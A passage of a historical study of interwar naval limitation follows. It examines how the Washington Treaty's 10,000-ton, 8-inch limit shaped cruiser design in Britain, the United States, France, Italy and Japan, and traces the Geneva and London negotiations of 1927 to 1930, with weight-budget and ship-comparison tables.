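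Yet the United States, which had the best argument from range, was the slowest of the three largest naval powers to build. The same argument had applied in 1921, when Washington refused to pay for even five such ships. By 1924 Britain was ordering treaty cruisers, and Butler could present the American ones as necessary for equality. In December 1926 the navy's supporters asked for still more. They said that the United States was dropping to third or fourth among naval powers, according to the newspaper report *The American Navy*, and promised "the greatest desirable radius of action". Range explains what kind of ship the US Navy asked for, but comparison with other fleets persuaded Congress to pay for it.

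Britain also needed long-range cruisers, but protecting its trade was a reason to build smaller ones. According to *Naval Evolution*, a 1924 newspaper report, Beatty put the length of Britain's trade routes at about 80,000 miles, with more than a thousand British merchant ships at sea on them at any moment. Protecting them required, above all, a large number of cruisers, which is why Dreyer preferred ships of 7,500 tons. The trade routes can explain why Britain wanted so many long-range cruisers, but the 8-inch gun and the last 2,000 tons make more sense as a precaution against other navies' ships.

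Another explanation is that Japan built cruisers to compensate for the battleship ratio, which held it to three-fifths of the British and American totals. The numbers only partly support this. Japan had built or planned eight treaty cruisers, while the United States had authorised eight but begun only two. However, Japan's eight were almost exactly three-fifths of the British Empire's thirteen, the same proportion as in battleships. Japan had also chosen 8-inch guns for its 7,100-ton ships before it accepted the ratio. Nor can compensation explain the race as a whole, because the British Empire built the most treaty cruisers although no navy had a larger battleship allowance, and Italy built only two although its allowance was among the smallest.

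Jobs and bargaining affected the timing. MacDonald's five ships kept dockyard workers employed, and Butler saw bargaining value in cruisers that existed only on paper. Ships of 7,000 tons would have served either purpose equally well, so neither helps explain why the designs were so large.

### What contemporaries thought

By 1925 the Auckland Star was predicting "a new race in armaments", with cruisers in place of battleships. In June 1927 Earl Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at Jutland in 1916, wanted a lower limit. The Dunstan Times reported him as saying that the 10,000-ton limit had immediately made nearly every British cruiser obsolete and had imposed that size on all future ones. Time said that the Washington rule had led to a new type of ship. Because the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, the magazine added, matching Britain would now require Americans to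 spend at least $140 million on cruisers alone.

Hurd disagreed with almost all of this. He denied there was a race, because the British Empire had 62 cruisers built or building in 1926 compared with 127 in 1914. He also denied that the treaty had made cruisers bigger. Before the war Britain had 38 large cruisers averaging over 11,000 tons, some with 9.2-inch guns, and the treaty prohibited such ships. He thought the new cruisers would certainly have been larger without the treaty.

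His totals are weak evidence against a race. They include old and small ships, and by his own figures the Japanese total rose from 23 to 39 and the American from 25 to 37, while the British total halved. The very large pre-war ships were armoured cruisers, a type that navies had given up after the battlecruiser appeared. His claim about size is harder to dismiss, since the British staff's requirements in 1921 had led to estimates of 12,000 tons and more. Even Hurd accepted that most cruisers then under construction would have the maximum displacement and guns, and that the Admiralty had "of course" gone to the 8-inch limit.

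The 1931 article goes furthest in blaming the treaty. It argues that the treaty's drafters apparently had no idea that by limiting certain features of a ship they were "forcing upon navies a new type". War experience gave European navies no reason to want the 10,000-ton, 8-inch cruiser, but once it existed, none of them could do without it. The article also describes effects on other types of ship. Aircraft carriers would need 8-inch guns and either high speed or heavy protection to survive a meeting with a treaty cruiser. Destroyers were growing larger and faster, partly because the treaty cruiser was big enough to be worth a torpedo. Only the battlecruiser could reliably hunt it, and the world had seven battlecruisers and about ten times as many treaty cruisers. The article therefore expected navies to want a new, smaller kind of battlecruiser next.

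## Designing a warship to weigh 10,000 tons

The treaty limited a cruiser's weight, but designers could choose how to use that weight. In the first treaty cruisers, they used it for guns and speed and left little for armour. Ships begun around 1930 under the same limit had about the same guns but much thicker armour.

### The weight budget

A treaty cruiser's hull, machinery, guns, armour, equipment, crew and stores could weigh no more than 10,000 tons in total. The US Navy's design sketches, listed by the Naval Historical Center, show how this limit changed the designer's work. In January 1921 the navy's design bureau drew a 33-knot cruiser with eight 8-inch guns at 10,250 tons, and another with the same guns and a speed of 35 knots at 10,750 tons. After the treaty, the bureau could no longer draw a bigger ship to get more speed. All fourteen of its 1925 sketches for what became the *Pensacola*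 class have the same displacement, 11,410 tons by the bureau's own measure, which apparently included some fuel. The sketches have between eight and twelve guns and speeds from 32.5 to 34.2 knots.

Extra speed added a lot of weight because the power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, and even more steeply near top speed. *Machinery Weights in Modern Warships*, a naval engineering paper from between the wars, breaks down the weight of turbines, boilers, shafts and piping for several types of ship. Its figures come to about 46 pounds per horsepower for a cruiser. A battleship needed more than 100, partly because it had many small boilers and more duplicate machinery in case of damage. By the cube rule, raising an 80,000-horsepower cruiser from 31.5 to 33 knots takes about 12,000 more horsepower, or roughly 250 tons of machinery.

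Armour was just as heavy, at about 41 pounds for a square foot of steel an inch thick. If a cruiser's belt, the strip of armour along the waterline, is 300 feet long and 12 feet deep on each side, each inch of thickness adds about 130 tons. Each inch on an armoured deck of 300 by 60 feet adds about 330 tons. The 250 tons needed for an extra knot and a half of speed could instead make this belt almost two inches thicker, or the deck three-quarters of an inch thicker.

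Engineers could lighten the machinery, but usually with drawbacks. Destroyers burned oil faster in each boiler, which shortened the boilers' lives and, according to the paper, saved only about a pound per horsepower. In an 80,000-horsepower cruiser that is 36 tons. More efficient machinery was heavier, and the treaty counted its extra weight towards the limit but not the weight of the fuel it saved. A designer short of tons therefore had a reason to accept less efficient engines.

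The paper also warns against judging ships by press reports. If two 10,000-ton cruisers have the same speed and protection but one has more guns, the designers of that ship probably accepted less durable engines, or guns that load more slowly or cannot elevate as far.

### Where *Kent*'s weight went

*A Historical Review of Cruiser Characteristics, Roles and Missions* (Walsh, 2005) lists Britain's *Kent* class as displacing 9,750 tons, with eight 8-inch guns and 80,000-horsepower engines. The rough weight budget below starts from those figures and uses the belt and deck areas from the example above. Every row except the total is an estimate.

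| Item | Tons | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 1,640 | 80,000 horsepower at 46 pounds each |
| Barrels of the 8-inch guns | 140 | Eight, at about 17 tons each |
| Shells for them | 140 | 150 per gun, at 256 pounds each |
| Armoured deck | 450 | 1.375 inches thick |
| Side plating | 130 | 1 inch thick |
| Hull, turrets, magazine armour, smaller weapons, equipment, crew and stores | 7,250 | Remainder |
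| **Total** | **9,750** | |

The hull makes up most of the last row. Britain wanted a long, ocean-going hull with high sides for the trade routes, and it could not shrink much without performing worse in bad weather. The deck and side plating together weigh only about a third as much as the engines.

The Admiralty had wanted 33 knots, and the Director of Naval Construction had planned to leave out the belt. They compromised on 31.5 knots and 1 inch of side plating, which could stop splinters but not shells. The magazines, where an explosion would destroy the ship, had boxes of armour 1 to 4 inches thick. To save more weight, the ships went to sea with four old single-barrelled anti-aircraft guns in place of the two eight-barrelled mountings in the design. By Navypedia's figures, ships of the class came out 130 to 250 tons under the limit.

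### The first ships and their successors

Other navies divided the weight differently. In the table, the first five classes date from the mid-1920s and the last three from around 1930.

| Class | 8-inch guns | Torpedo tubes | Horsepower | Design speed (knots) | Side armour (inches) | Deck armour (inches) | Official standard displacement (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kent* (Britain) | 8 | 8 | 80,000 | 31.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 9,750–9,870 |
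| *Pensacola* (United States) | 10 | 6 | 107,000 | 32.5 | 2.5–4 | 1–1.75 | 9,100 |
| *Duquesne* (France) | 8 | 6 | 118,000 | 34 | None | 1.2 | 10,000 |
| *Trento* (Italy) | 8 | 8 | 150,000 | 36 | 2.8 | 0.8–2 | 10,000 |
| *Myōkō* (Japan) | 10 | 12 | 130,000 | 35.5 | 4 | 1.4 | 10,000 |
| *New Orleans* (United States) | 9 | None | 107,000 | 32.7 | 3–5 | 2.25 | About 10,000 |
| *Zara* (Italy) | 8 | None | 95,000 | 32 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 10,000 |
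| *Algérie* (France) | 8 | 6 | 83,000 | 31 | 4.3 | 1.2–3.1 | 10,000 |

The Japanese and Italian ships weighed more than their official figures, so their rows overstate what was possible on 10,000 tons. That includes *Myōkō*, which seems to escape the trade-off with ten guns, a 4-inch belt and a speed of over 35 knots.

France gave up the most protection for speed. Its designers enlarged the *Duguay-Trouin* design and aimed for 34 knots, but the same type of machinery would have put the new ships 200 tons over the limit, so the navy asked engine builders for something lighter. Even so, the naval staff had to accept 75-millimetre anti-aircraft guns instead of 100-millimetre ones, and six torpedo tubes instead of eight. *Duquesne* had no armour belt, and the plates around its magazines and turrets were only 1.2 inches thick.

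Italy ordered two ships in response and aimed for an even higher speed, 36 knots. *Trieste*, the second ship of the *Trento* class, reached 35.65 knots on trials, but only when carrying very little. In service the class could make about 31 knots, no faster than *Kent*, which had little more than half the power. Both guns in each Italian turret shared a single cradle, which saved weight, but they were so close together that their shells disturbed each other in flight, making the ships' fire less accurate.

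Critics noticed the thin armour early. Scientific American asked in *The Treaty Cruiser* (1926) whether the type was worthwhile, under a subtitle about speed and guns "offset by poor protection", when the United States had barely begun building its first one. According to the 1931 U.S. Naval Institute article, treaty cruisers "cannot long survive contact with each other". The article attributed their modest speed to designers who had taken weight from the engines and used it for guns and some ability to withstand damage, though not enough to survive near a battle line.

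The U.S. Naval Institute (1939) later published the milder view that the armour of treaty cruisers differed less from that of earlier cruisers than critics claimed, and that better knowledge of protection might even have made the new ships harder to sink. The point is fair as far as armour thickness goes, but earlier light cruisers were expected to face 6-inch shells and treaty cruisers 8-inch ones, so the same thickness protected treaty cruisers less.

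Designers accepted the risk partly because no armour belt light enough for a 10,000-ton ship would keep out 8-inch shells at every likely range, whereas each additional gun or knot brought some advantage. Newspapers and rival navies also compared ships by their guns and speed. A ship with eight guns would look inferior to a foreign one with ten, even if it had better armour, because few outsiders knew how thick the armour was.

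### *Pensacola* and the unused tons

The American designers tried to fit more guns into the limit than anyone except the Japanese. A November 1923 sketch had twelve 8-inch guns in four triple turrets and a speed of 34 knots. In January 1925 the bureau compared twelve-gun ships of 32.5 or 33 knots with nine-gun ships of 32.8 knots. In February it drew a ten-gun ship of 34.2 knots. The last two sketches, from April, kept the ten guns but reduced the speed to 32.5 knots, and the navy built ships with that combination. By the cube rule, keeping the extra 1.7 knots would have required about 370 more tons of machinery.

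*Pensacola* and its sister ship *Salt Lake City* had two twin turrets and two triple ones, with the triple turrets mounted above the twins. The twins went lower because the hull could be narrower beneath them, and a hull with narrower ends needs less power. Lowering the hull's sides saved part of the weight needed for the tenth gun but made the ships wetter and less seaworthy. Designers put drinking water in the overhanging backs of the turrets, because the turrets needed a counterweight there and the ship had to carry the water anyway.

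The belt was 2.5 inches thick in some places and 4 inches in others. According to later calculations in History of War's *Pensacola Class Cruisers*, it would keep out 5.1-inch shells beyond 8,000 yards, but an 8-inch shell could pierce it from as far away as 24,000 yards. The deck over the magazines was vulnerable at 16,000 yards. Shells fall more steeply at long range, so a deck becomes easier to pierce as the distance grows, while a belt becomes harder. If the deck began to fail at 16,000 yards, 8-inch guns could pierce the belt or the deck at any range, and both between 16,000 and 24,000 yards.

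The navy accepted this because it wrongly believed it had no tonnage left for armour. According to Walsh, *Salt Lake City* was designed to displace 11,568 tons at full load but weighed 10,666 tons on delivery, about 900 tons less. In treaty terms, the *Pensacola* class displaced about 9,100 tons. On the figures in the example above, 900 tons would have added more than 3 inches to the belt and more than an inch to the deck.

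Walsh blames cautious estimates by the navy's designers. *New Cruisers Well Protected*, a newspaper report from the early 1930s, adds that the designers had allowed a large safety margin for fear of exceeding the limit. At the same time, the navy paid builders a bonus for every ton they saved, so they used electric welding, aluminium and other light metals.

The limit encouraged this kind of caution because nobody could be sure of a ship's final weight until it was almost complete. A ship 100 tons over the limit broke the treaty, while being 100 tons under only meant having less armour than it could have had. The United States took the limit seriously and stayed well below it. Governments that were less worried about a breach could use the whole allowance or exceed it.

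The shortage of weight also affected how the ships handled. Their metacentric height, a measure of how strongly a ship tends to right itself, was too large, so they rolled quickly and deeply. In early 1931 *Salt Lake City* rolled so violently on the way to Guantanamo that it broke the topmast it needed for long-range radio. Walsh's explanation, the large metacentric height, fits better than the claim in some accounts that the class was top-heavy, because a top-heavy ship tends to roll slowly. The light hulls, which led Navy officers to call the ships "tinclads", also vibrated at high speed, and firing all three guns of a turret together could damage them.

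The next six ships, the *Northampton* class, were already under construction when the navy realized how much weight it had left over. *Northampton* was about 600 tons under the limit. The newspaper report put the shortfall at about 1,000 tons for each of the first eight cruisers, or 8,000 in all. If *Northampton* was typical of its class, Walsh's figures suggest about 5,400 tons in total. Either way, the navy left more than half a cruiser's worth of legal tonnage unused. It could not add those tons to another 8-inch cruiser, because each ship had its own limit.

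### How later ships gained armour

The *Northampton* class carried nine guns in three triple turrets instead of ten in four. Giving up one gun saved the weight of a whole turret and the armour around it, as well as the space beneath it. The designers put some of these savings into seaworthiness and comfort before armour, making the hull higher at the bow and giving each man about 15% more room. These were the first large American warships designed for bunks instead of hammocks, because the navy was losing sailors through desertion and low re-enlistment.

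Once the navy knew about the spare weight, it added protection to ships already under construction. The *Portland* class was an improved *Northampton*, but this time the weight estimates were too low. *Indianapolis* weighed 12,755 tons with a full load, almost 1,200 more than planned. Full load includes fuel, which the treaty limit did not count, so this figure does not show that the ship exceeded the limit.

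The *New Orleans* class used the weight better. Its designed full load was 11,585 tons, only 17 more than *Salt Lake City*'s, but it had a thicker armor belt and deck and a slightly higher designed speed. It carried one gun fewer, and it had no torpedo tubes because war games at the Naval War College suggested that a cruiser would seldom get to fire torpedoes and that carrying them was dangerous. The navy thought the design so much better that it tried to switch five cruisers it had already ordered to the new design. It managed this for the three in its own yards, but changing the private builders' contracts for *Portland* and *Indianapolis* would have cost too much.

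Most of the American improvement therefore came from accurate estimates and a better layout. According to the newspaper report, some officers wanted to trade speed for even more deck armour in the last ships, but the navy's leaders preferred to keep the speed.

France and Italy did give up speed. Italian officers worried about the *Trento* class's thin armour before the ships were launched, and the navy followed them with the *Zara* class, which had 55,000 fewer horsepower and side armour more than twice as thick. At 46 pounds per horsepower, the smaller engines would have saved about 1,100 tons. That was not enough, and *Zara* still exceeded 10,000 tons by a wide margin, so it is weak evidence of what a navy could achieve within the limit.

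The French ships are better evidence, because France built three designs in turn with the same eight guns and the same official displacement:

- ***Duquesne*** had a designed speed of 34 knots and no belt.
- ***Suffren***, the next class, had a designed speed of 32 knots and a 2-inch belt.
- ***Algérie***, which France ordered in 1930 to answer *Zara*, had a designed speed of 31 knots and a belt of about 4 inches.

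*Algérie*'s engines produced about 35,000 horsepower less than *Duquesne*'s, which would have saved perhaps 700 tons if the machinery had weighed the same per horsepower. The designers used six boilers instead of eight, with higher pressure and hotter steam, and grouped them together so that the ship could have a single funnel. The hull was 5 metres shorter, and its builders mostly welded the plates instead of riveting them, which saved the weight of the overlaps that riveting requires. *Algérie* was three knots slower than *Duquesne* but gained a belt, a thicker deck and protection against torpedoes. It also had twelve 100-millimetre anti-aircraft guns, where *Duquesne* had eight of 75 millimetres, and could travel 8,000 nautical miles at 15 knots instead of 5,000. The fuel for the longer range did not count towards the limit.

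Armour could also form part of the hull's structure. Builders traditionally bolted hard armour plates through a layer of teak onto a finished hull, so the plates added weight but no strength. In the small cruiser *Arethusa*, which Britain completed in 1914, they riveted a belt of tough steel directly into the side of the hull. Walsh thinks this saved weight mainly by eliminating the wood and bolts. Japan used the method in its 7,100-ton cruisers of the early 1920s, which had 3 inches of side armour and a designed speed of 34.5 knots.

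A lighter hull left less room for later changes. In the mid-1930s Britain added a belt 4.5 inches thick but only 6 feet deep to the *Kent* class, using the tons left over from construction and about 200 more freed by removing other things. On two ships the yards also cut the hull down by a whole deck near the stern, but the class still probably ended up over the limit. The similar cruiser *London* had a more ambitious rebuild between 1938 and 1941. Her designers had saved weight by making the hull only as strong as the original ship required, and the extra weight the rebuild added at both ends overstrained it. Cracks appeared in the upper deck. When engineers reinforced the deck, the strain moved lower and the hull cracked below the waterline. Repairs continued into 1943.

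Britain also planned two treaty cruisers, *Surrey* and *Northumberland*, that would have given up 2 knots for better armour, but the government cancelled them in January 1930. All four European and American navies moved towards heavier armour after their first ships, although Britain never finished a 10,000-ton, 8-inch cruiser of this kind.

### What converged and what did not

The five navies converged on the two quantities that the treaty limited. Official displacements were mostly within a few hundred tons of 10,000, and every class had 8-inch guns. Even the number of guns varied only from eight to ten. But engine power ranged from 80,000 to 150,000 horsepower, and belt armor from none to almost 6 inches thick. *Myōkō* had twelve torpedo tubes, while *New Orleans* and *Zara* had none.

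Range also differed, largely because of geography. *Trento* could cover 4,160 nautical miles at 16 knots, which was enough for the Mediterranean. *New Orleans* was designed for the Pacific, with a range of 10,000 nautical miles at 15 knots. Published figures for *Kent* vary widely, from 8,000 nautical miles at 10 knots to 13,300 at 12, but each ship in the class carried at least 3,200 tons of oil, about a third of its standard displacement. *Duquesne* carried little more than 1,800 tons.

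Rivals copied each other in these respects too. *Duquesne* prompted Italy to order *Trento*, and *Zara* led France to build *Algérie*. Neither country could legally respond with a larger ship or a bigger gun, so each tried to get more out of the same tonnage. The cap limited the ships' official size, but their quality kept improving. Ten treaty cruisers built in 1931 would probably have beaten ten built in 1925, even though the two fleets were equal in tonnage and gun calibre.

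### *York* and *Exeter*

Two British ships, *York* and *Exeter*, were clear exceptions to building at full size. *York* displaced about 8,250 tons and *Exeter* slightly more, and each carried only six 8-inch guns. The Admiralty had planned the smaller type to get more ships. Six cruisers of 8,250 tons total 49,500 tons, almost the same as five of 10,000 tons. By the government's 1929 estimates, the six would have cost £10.8 million and the five £10.9 million.

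A sixth ship was valuable to a navy with many sea routes to patrol. But the six smaller ships would have carried 36 guns in total, while the five larger ones would have carried 40. *York* had three-quarters of *Kent*'s guns for more than four-fifths of the weight and price, because a cruiser with one fewer turret still needs powerful engines and a seaworthy hull. In a one-on-one fight, *York* would have started at a disadvantage against any full-sized treaty cruiser.

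Britain built no more of these smaller cruisers. Budget cuts and a change of government ended the programme, so it is unclear whether the Admiralty would have kept to the smaller size. No other signatory began building an 8-inch cruiser of less than about 10,000 tons after 1924.

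## From the failed Geneva Conference to the London Treaty, 1927 to 1930

By 1927 the Royal Navy's leaders wanted to undo the 10,000-ton limit. Earl Jellicoe called it the greatest mistake of the Washington conference, according to an April 1927 newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive. President Coolidge gave Britain a chance to change the limit when he invited the other Washington signatories to a conference on smaller warships. France and Italy refused, so only Britain, the United States and Japan met at Geneva on 20 June. The talks ended on 4 August without a treaty, and agreement on cruisers took almost three more years.

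### What each side proposed at Geneva

Hugh Gibson, the chief American delegate, proposed extending the 5:5:3 ratio to the total tonnage of cruisers. Within its total, each navy could build as many 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns as it liked. William Bridgeman, First Lord of the Admiralty, wanted the ratio to apply only to 8-inch cruisers. Once the three powers had agreed on the number of these, all later cruisers would be limited to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns (Hansard, 1927).

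Bridgeman named no total. Fanning (1994), in *Peace And Disarmament*, recounts that the Americans were shocked to learn that Britain wanted about 600,000 tons for seventy cruisers, fifteen with 8-inch guns and fifty-five smaller ones.

| Proposal | Britain and United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Ships with 8-inch guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, 20 June | 250,000–300,000 each | 150,000–180,000 | Any number within the total |
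| British, late June | About 600,000 for Britain | No figure | Fifteen for Britain, others by ratio |
| American, 5 July | No more than 400,000 each | By ratio | Any number within the total |
| Japanese, 8 July (including destroyers) | 450,000 each | 300,000 | No figure |
| Anglo-Japanese, 17 July (including destroyers) | 500,000 each | 325,000 | 12, 12 and 8 |

A halfway compromise could not reconcile the American and British plans. Each navy favoured the kind of limit that would restrict it least. If Britain had accepted the American ceiling of 400,000 tons and kept fifteen 10,000-ton ships, its other fifty-five cruisers would have averaged about 4,500 tons. At 300,000 tons they would have averaged 2,700, little more than a large destroyer. The United States wanted about twenty-five 8-inch ships and had little use for the small cruisers that Britain wanted to allow in large numbers.

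Admiral Field, the Deputy Chief of Naval Staff, told the conference that nations always build up to the maximum size. A June report in Papers Past gave the same British argument, based on "experience after the Washington Conference". Admiral de Bon had said much the same about battleships in 1921, but now a government was using the argument as a reason to lower the cruiser limit.

A total limit weakened Field's point only for a navy that needed many ships, since building large ones would leave it with fewer. The Americans could use their whole allowance on 10,000-ton cruisers without leaving any trade route uncovered, and Britain would then have to match those ships or accept being outgunned. A British source in the Marine Review (1927) objected to the offer of equal tonnage on these grounds, saying that Britain could build fifty 5,000-ton cruisers against twenty-five American ships of 10,000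 tons, but that this balance would be "absolutely unreal" in a war.

### Trade routes, bases and merchant ships

Jellicoe explained the figure of seventy cruisers at a public session on 14 July. A fleet of fifteen capital ships needed twenty-five cruisers, at five cruisers for every three capital ships. That left forty-five to protect trade, of which twelve would be refitting or refuelling at any time. The remaining thirty-three had 80,000 miles of sea routes to cover, or about 2,500 miles each. The Spectator (1927) defended the number, arguing that British trade travelled over longer routes than any other nation's.

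Fanning thinks Jellicoe's calculation proved the opposite of what Jellicoe intended, because one cruiser for every 2,500 miles could not reliably stop a raider, and neither could any number Britain might afford. The British also contradicted themselves. In public they called seventy cruisers an absolute need, which no foreign navy should find threatening. But on 20 May Lord Beatty, the First Sea Lord, had told the Cabinet that he based the figure on the estimated strength of other powers. Austen Chamberlain, the Foreign Secretary, said in July that if the United States matched Britain's cruisers, Japan would build more and Britain would have to follow. If he was right, seventy would meet Britain's needs only while the United States had fewer.

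The Americans argued that they needed large ships because they had to cover long distances and lacked bases. The General Board also refused to divide cruisers into classes, because it feared having to build small, short-range ships. Chamberlain's naval advisers answered that a 7,500-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns could travel 7,000 to 8,000 miles at cruising speed. Secretary of State Frank Kellogg privately thought that the US Navy could use such ships from Hawaii and the mainland, but he deferred to the admirals on technical matters.

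The need for range was an argument for larger cruisers, but not for 8-inch guns. The better American argument for the guns concerned merchant ships. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* puts Britain's advantage in large merchant ships that could be converted to cruisers at five to one. The Washington Treaty let owners strengthen these ships' decks in peacetime for guns of up to 6 inches. If new cruisers could carry nothing larger, a converted liner would have guns of the same calibre as a purpose-built American warship. For Admiralty officials, several dozen such liners were one reason to prefer the 6-inch gun.

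According to Papers Past's *Whose Limits?*, Bridgeman complained that it was absurd for Britain to have to build a type of cruiser it did not want just to suit America. Yet by then Britain had begun or ordered eleven treaty cruisers, and the United States had begun two. Britain's dislike of the type was probably sincere. Beatty told the Cabinet that Washington had forced it on Britain, and the Admiralty would gladly have given it up if every other navy had done so at the same time.

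### How the conference failed

After the session of 14 July, TIME's *Limitations Deadlock* reported that the Americans could accept either Britain's high total or Japan's lower one, if those two countries could agree. Three days later, Britain and Japan agreed on a plan that set a combined total for cruisers and destroyers, with a separate quota of 8-inch ships, and allowed only 6-inch guns on other new cruisers. A British expert quoted in Papers Past stressed that the plan would meet Britain's need for many small cruisers.

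The American delegation advised Washington to reject the plan. It objected to the 6-inch rule and to Japan's share, which was 65% of the American total instead of 60%. It also objected to letting navies keep some old ships on top of their totals, because the British and Japanese ones were newer than the American ones. On 19 July Gibson cabled Washington that the United States should insist that the total be only slightly above what Britain already had in service and under construction, and that no limit on cruiser size rule out an efficient battery of 8-inch guns.

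The main obstacle became the size of the guns on the smaller cruisers. If navies could put 8-inch guns on ships of 7,500 or 8,000 tons, a quota on 10,000-ton cruisers would mean little, and Britain's many ships with 6-inch guns would still be outranged. Winston Churchill, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Beatty persuaded the Cabinet to insist on a 6-inch limit. Lord Cecil, who led the delegation with Bridgeman, threatened to resign over this, and did so after the conference failed.

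Fanning blames the failure mainly on Coolidge and the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, neither of whom wanted a treaty enough to overrule his admirals. Rear Admiral Schofield, an American adviser, wrote that the United States would lose little by breaking up the conference if the alternative was to sacrifice its interests. Shipbuilders had also paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to work against a treaty at Geneva. He fed anti-British material to reporters, but Fanning finds that he had little influence on the delegates.

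### New plans and a new American programme

In 1928 Britain tried again, this time with France. The two governments agreed to seek limits on cruisers with guns of 7 inches or more and on large submarines, but not on the number of cruisers with smaller guns. This gave Britain the freedom it had wanted at Geneva, without the limit on total cruiser strength it had been willing to discuss there. Rear Admiral Hilary Jones, who had been a delegate at Geneva, objected that a treaty must not "close the spigot and leave the bunghole open". He said that limiting only some types would encourage competition in the rest. The United States rejected the plan in September.

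Kellogg had already decided that the best answer was to pass the navy's building bill. The original version included twenty-five 8-inch cruisers in a $725 million programme. After peace groups campaigned against it, the navy reduced its request to fifteen cruisers and an aircraft carrier, which Congress approved in February 1929. Together with the eight cruisers of 1924, this brought the number of 8-inch ships built, building or authorised to twenty-three. Britain, meanwhile, postponed two cruisers from its 1927 programme and cancelled an 8-inch ship from the next.

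Several congressmen said the failure at Geneva had changed their minds. Charles Abernathy of North Carolina said he would have voted against new ships before the conference failed. Allen Treadway of Massachusetts said that if other nations rejected American views, the country was "practically forced to keep up with whatever programs they may set up". The Washington limit determined what kind of cruiser Congress paid for, but the lack of an agreed cruiser total helped the navy get fifteen at once.

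The twenty-three ships and the ten existing light cruisers of the *Omaha* class would give the United States a little over 300,000 tons, about the treaty limit Gibson had proposed in 1927. But more than three-quarters of that tonnage would be in 8-inch ships, and the United States would have eight more of those than Britain had wanted for itself.

### The yardstick

Herbert Hoover became president in March 1929, and Ramsay MacDonald returned to office in June. Both wanted a treaty, but they also had to convince voters and navies that the two fleets would be equal. Equality was hard to define between a fleet of large 8-inch ships and one made up mostly of small 6-inch ships. At the State Department in February, Jones had suggested that a formula could express the value of a 6-inch cruiser as a fraction of that of a 10,000-ton, 8-inch one. Gibson announced the idea in April, and it became known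 as the "yardstick".

The formula's three factors were tonnage, age and guns. According to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, Jones valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 and an 8-inch gun at 1.00. The smaller gun fired faster, and he thought it just as effective at normal battle ranges. A cruiser at the end of its twenty-year life kept 60% of its original value in his scheme and 50% in the General Board's.

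If the factors are multiplied together, a new 10,000-ton ship with 8-inch guns counts as 10,000 tons. A new 5,400-ton ship with 6-inch guns counts as 5,400 × 0.96, or about 5,180 tons. At twenty years old, the smaller ship counts as about 3,110 tons by Jones's age factor and 2,590 by the Board's. A navy with many old, small cruisers could therefore have more actual tonnage than its rival without being rated as stronger.

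By these values, one treaty cruiser was worth 1.9 new ships of 5,400 tons. MacDonald thought it was worth between two and a half and four and a half small cruisers, and once wrote that large cruisers were worth "almost an infinity of smaller craft". Each side rated the other's ships highly. Giving small cruisers a higher value made Britain's fleet look stronger and let the United States claim more tonnage to match it, while MacDonald's estimate made the American programme look stronger.

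American officers did not value the guns consistently either. In November 1928 Rear Admiral Andrew Long of the General Board had told Congress that if a 10,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns met one with 8-inch guns, "its chances of victory would be zero". That is hard to reconcile with a value of 0.96. Jones was comparing the weight of shells at normal battle range, while Long was imagining a duel in which the 8-inch ship could fight from farther away. Any single value for the gun would have depended on assumptions about how the battle would be fought.

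The General Board distrusted the yardstick formula because the gun and age factors were subjective, and the Americans did not tell the British what values they were using. At a White House meeting with Hoover in September 1929, the Board demanded more 8-inch ships than MacDonald would allow. Henry Stimson, the new Secretary of State, later recalled Jones dismissing the yardstick there as camouflage. Both governments had given up on it by February 1930, but it had restarted the talks by letting the Americans consider a larger British tonnage without appearing to concede superiority.

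### Fifty British cruisers

MacDonald asked for sixty cruisers in early summer 1929 but had lowered the figure to fifty by September. The fifty would total 339,000 tons, and fifteen of them would carry 8-inch guns. If those fifteen averaged 10,000 tons, they would use 150,000 tons and leave 189,000 for the other thirty-five, an average of 5,400 tons each.

That was well below the 7,500-ton maximum Britain had proposed at Geneva. It was possible because many of the thirty-five would be small ships from the war years, but it left little room to replace them with larger ones. With the same 189,000 tons, Britain could have twenty-seven cruisers of 7,000 tons or eighteen of 10,000. For the first time, if Britain built a larger cruiser, it would have to give up part of another.

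MacDonald would accept no more than eighteen 8-inch cruisers for the United States, five fewer than Congress had authorised. The Board lowered its figure to twenty-one. MacDonald argued that if the Americans had more than eighteen, Japan would ask for more too, and Australia, New Zealand and Britain could not accept the result. American naval records show little sign that Jones or the Board had seriously considered Japan's response.

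### "An artificial type"

The five Washington powers met in London in January 1930. This time the American delegation's naval adviser, chosen by Hoover, was Admiral William Pratt, who supported limitation and liked the 6-inch gun. The delegation's draft plan gave up three of the twenty-one 8-inch cruisers that the General Board wanted and in return raised the American allowance of new 6-inch cruisers from 35,000 tons to 70,000.

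On the morning of 28 January Captain A. H. Van Keuren, chief of design at the navy's construction bureau, attacked the treaty cruiser before the American delegates. He called it "an artificial type" that violated "all tenets of good design", because the General Board had sacrificed protection to get speed and the heavier guns. He wanted eighteen treaty cruisers and additional cruisers with a new 6-inch gun. He complained that the Board had refused to order a new design for the 6-inch ship.

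Jones replied that afternoon. He said the United States could never equal Britain in overall sea power because Britain had more bases and merchant ships. The United States therefore needed equality in warships, he said, and in particular "cruisers of long range and greater power of survival". He added that the Board's programme would cost less because it contained fewer ships. Senator David Reed, one of the delegates, asked whether he would prefer a 9,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns. Jones said he would take the 8-inch ship but would like to keep the option of either gun.

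The two sides were partly talking about different weapons. According to Fanning, the Board compared the 8-inch gun with the slow-loading 6-inch gun of the *Omaha* class, while Pratt's side had in mind a new 6-inch gun that fired faster. Van Keuren had the better case on protection, because the first American treaty cruisers were vulnerable to 8-inch shells at every likely range. Jones's phrase "power of survival" therefore described their reach more than their armour. But some of this weakness was already being corrected in the *New Orleans* design under the same limit, which suggests that the type was less hopeless than Van Keuren made it sound.

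Hardly anyone on the American side questioned the 10,000-ton size. Captain Harry Yarnell, the navy's chief engineer, supported Van Keuren and suggested a 10,000-ton cruiser with twelve 6-inch guns. Even officers who thought the existing cruiser was badly designed were arguing about what to put on a ship of that size.

British officers had a similar argument but gave more weight to rivals' ships. Tests suggested that the 8-inch gun was potentially better despite its defects, but the Admiralty chose 6-inch ships because it could have more of them for the money. Some officers preferred the 6-inch ship unless British cruisers might have to fight 10,000-ton ships, in which case "the proper answer is to have 10,000-ton cruisers ourselves". This is some of the clearest evidence that the Royal Navy built treaty cruisers because other navies might have them.

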